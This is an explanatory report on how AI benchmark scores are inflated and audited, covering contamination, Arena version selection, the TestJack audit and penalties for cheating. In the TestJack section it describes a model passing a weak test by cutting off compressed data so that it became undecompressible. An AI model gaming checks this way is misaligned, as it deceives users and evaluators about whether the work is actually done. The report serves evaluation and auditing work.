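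The study covers one especially profitable kind of search, so it can't show how common spam is in general. A page that earns commission isn't necessarily spam, though Bevendorff and colleagues found the two increasingly hard to tell apart. Google reported in April 2024 that its latest changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 45%. Both findings could be true, since a large overall reduction can still leave plenty of spam in searches where a high ranking is worth a lot of money.

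### Removing credit from AI results

Excluding a leaked test item from the score is AI evaluation's closest equivalent to ignoring a bad link. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for contamination-adjusted scores to become standard, but its own Anti-Hack score counts every leaked item as wrong, which is closer to a penalty.

Counting memorized problems as wrong can give a very different score from leaving them out. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 base model scored 98.8% on the HumanEval programming problems and reproduced 73.8% of them from memory. Counting those as wrong, as the Anti-Hack score does, lowers the result to 25.8%. Leaving them out gives about 98%, because the model solved nearly all of the other problems. The 98% may be somewhat too high, but 25.8% clearly understates the model's ability, so the Anti-Hack score is more useful as a deterrent or a warning than as a measurement.

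Chatbot Arena has promised another discount: if a developer tests more than ten versions of a model, the score will stay provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. Suppose a model has 3,000 votes from before its release and luck has added 14 points to its score. If the Arena combines the old and new votes, about 8 of those points will remain when the provisional label is removed. Using only the new votes would remove all 14, on average. A developer that tests exactly ten versions avoids the rule and could still gain about 9 points from luck if each score had a standard error of 6 points.

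Adding the public version of Llama 4 corrected the Arena's ranking but did not punish Meta, which had already advertised the higher score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* proposed stricter rules, including a public limit on the number of private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores. Such a ban would let readers see how many versions a developer had tried before finding a good one.

### Disqualification

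Competitions can impose tougher penalties because entrants accept the rules in advance. In 2015 the organisers of the ImageNet contest found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit results at least 200 times, when the limit was two submissions a week. They asked the team not to submit anything for a year, and Baidu dismissed the team's leader.

In January 2020 Kaggle disqualified the winners of a $10,000 contest to predict how quickly people would adopt pets from a website. The team had collected answers to the hidden test from the site and concealed them in its code. Another contestant discovered this months after the contest ended, while helping the site put the winning program to use. Kaggle could prove the cheating because it had the code. Cheating would be much harder to prove for a benchmark author who receives only a commercial model's answers.

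### Audit trails

An audit can also check the benchmark itself. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score should come with a record of:

- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed
- any requirements that the tests check but the tasks don't mention
- what the evaluator did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
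- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Ganhotra's main example is OpenAI's changing advice. In July 2026 OpenAI audited the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, its recommended replacement for SWE-bench Verified, found that about 30% were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If correct solutions failed every broken task, no model could honestly score much above 70%. The top model must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, either because the tests were too lenient or because the model had information about what they required.

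OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate old scores, which an audit trail would have made easy.

Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a private programming test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without saying what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. OpenAI and Anthropic did mention signs of memorisation on public programming benchmarks when they launched GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only in notes to the scores.

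Ganhotra's list mostly covers the benchmark, but even when the benchmark is sound, a developer can test many versions of a model and choose the best. A complete audit trail would also record how many versions the developer tested, whether the tested model is the one on sale, and what settings it used.

### TestJack

*TestJack*, an automated audit from October 2026, shows how much a benchmark's own tests can miss. It starts with programs that have already passed and looks for requirements they don't meet:

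1. An AI agent divides the task description into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover.
2. It reads the program and writes new tests for any requirement that the program seems to break.
3. It runs each new test on the benchmark's reference solution. If the reference solution fails, the agent doesn't use the test.
4. A second agent rejects tests that demand something the task didn't ask for.
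5. If the program fails a remaining test, TestJack rejects the pass and keeps the test as evidence that anyone can run again.

The researchers audited 4,487 passes by recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and TestJack rejected 34.4% of them.

| Benchmark | Passes audited | Passes rejected | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
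| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |

DeepSWE accounted for 80% of the rejections, and without it the overall rate is 18.6%. The low rate for SWE-bench Verified doesn't prove that its tests are better, because the researchers tried only one model on the two SWE-bench sets and the Verified tasks may have fewer requirements to miss.

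Some of the rejected programs look like gaming. In one DeepSWE task, a model had to produce compressed data, and the official test checked only that it was shorter than another file. The model cut off the end of the data to pass, so no program could decompress it. Others look like ordinary mistakes. In a task for a music server, a model wrote code to store the locations of album covers but did not create the database column for them. The official test never used the database, so the program passed.

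The 34.4% is evidence that passing the official tests often doesn't mean finishing the task. It isn't a rate of cheating, because TestJack isn't designed to distinguish gaming from carelessness. The corrected success rates may be too low, because TestJack audits only passes and so misses correct programs that faulty tests rejected. Such rejections were a large part of the problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

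The researchers also tried a cheaper method, which audits a few programs for each task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It cost $4,037 for three of the benchmarks, about 15% of the cost of the full audit, which implies that the full audit cost roughly $9 per program. The cheaper method found 72% of the passes that the full audit had rejected. But the full audit had rejected only about half of the passes that the cheaper method rejected, a mismatch the researchers blame mostly on ambiguous task descriptions.

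In one such task, a setting was supposed to show whether a window was following new text, but the description didn't say what it should show when automatic scrolling was off. All 30 audited programs handled this case differently from the reference solution, so they all failed the new test. TestJack treats a failure as a fault in the description if the requirement is unstated and more than half of the models miss it. This rule is a sensible protection against false accusations, but it can also excuse a real mistake that most models share.

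This kind of audit deters tuning without the need for secret rules, because developers can't train on tests that don't exist yet. The researchers compared it with an earlier method, SWE-ABS, which adds tests before seeing any programs. SWE-ABS caught only 10% of the passes that TestJack's full audit had rejected. The comparison favours TestJack because its own verdicts set the standard, but the gap is large enough to suggest that auditors benefit from seeing the programs first.

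### Who could impose a cost

Google can take away a site's visitors within hours, and the owner has no other way to appear in Google's results. Other parties can act against spammers too. In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues studied 52 campaigns that manipulated search results to sell counterfeit luxury goods. The countermeasures included seizing the sellers' domain names.

A benchmark's author has much less power. The author can remove a result or refuse new ones, but if the test is public, the developer can still run it privately and advertise the score. The developer can also switch to another benchmark or invent one. If the author removes a result months after a launch, the developer keeps most of what it gained from the publicity.

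Buyers have more influence, because developers want their money. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which benchmark scores were a routine part of choosing a model. A large company could ignore scores that lack an audit trail, test the leading models on its own work, or write minimum performance into the contract. Small customers can't afford much testing, so they would depend on large ones publishing their results.

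A regulator could treat a benchmark score in an advertisement like any other factual claim about a product and fine a company for misleading customers. This would cover scores that companies publish themselves, which leaderboards can't remove. But it would be slow, and some cases would be hard to prove, such as Meta's Llama 4 announcement, which was misleading but literally true.

Leaderboard operators can act fastest. They could suspend a developer that submits a special version or uses extra accounts, and display the reason next to its other results. This threat is weak if few people use the leaderboard, and operators also have a reason to be lenient, since a leaderboard without the best-known models would lose its readers.

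### Handling false accusations

Even a fairly accurate test for cheating can accuse many honest developers. Suppose 10 of 100 developers cheat, and the test catches 80% of cheats but also flags 5% of honest developers. It will flag 8 cheats and 4 or 5 honest developers, so more than a third of the accusations will be false. A false accusation does little harm if the evaluator retests the flagged models on new items, but serious harm if it bans them for a year.

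Contamination is a particularly poor reason for a ban, because the developer may not be responsible for it. A competitor could cause it by posting a benchmark's answers online and filtering them out of its own training data, much as a site owner can buy bad links for a rival. Discounting the leaked items would make this pointless. A ban is easier to justify when a developer uses dozens of accounts or submits a model that isn't the one on sale, because nobody else can do these things for it.

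Google's procedure for manual actions is a reasonable starting point for benchmark penalties, since Google tells the site owner what is wrong and allows a review. But Google is both accuser and judge, and a benchmark run by a company that sells services to developers would need someone independent to hear appeals. The accused developer should also get evidence it can check, such as TestJack's repeatable tests. If the test set is hidden, the evaluator would have to show the developer some of the secret items and then replace them.
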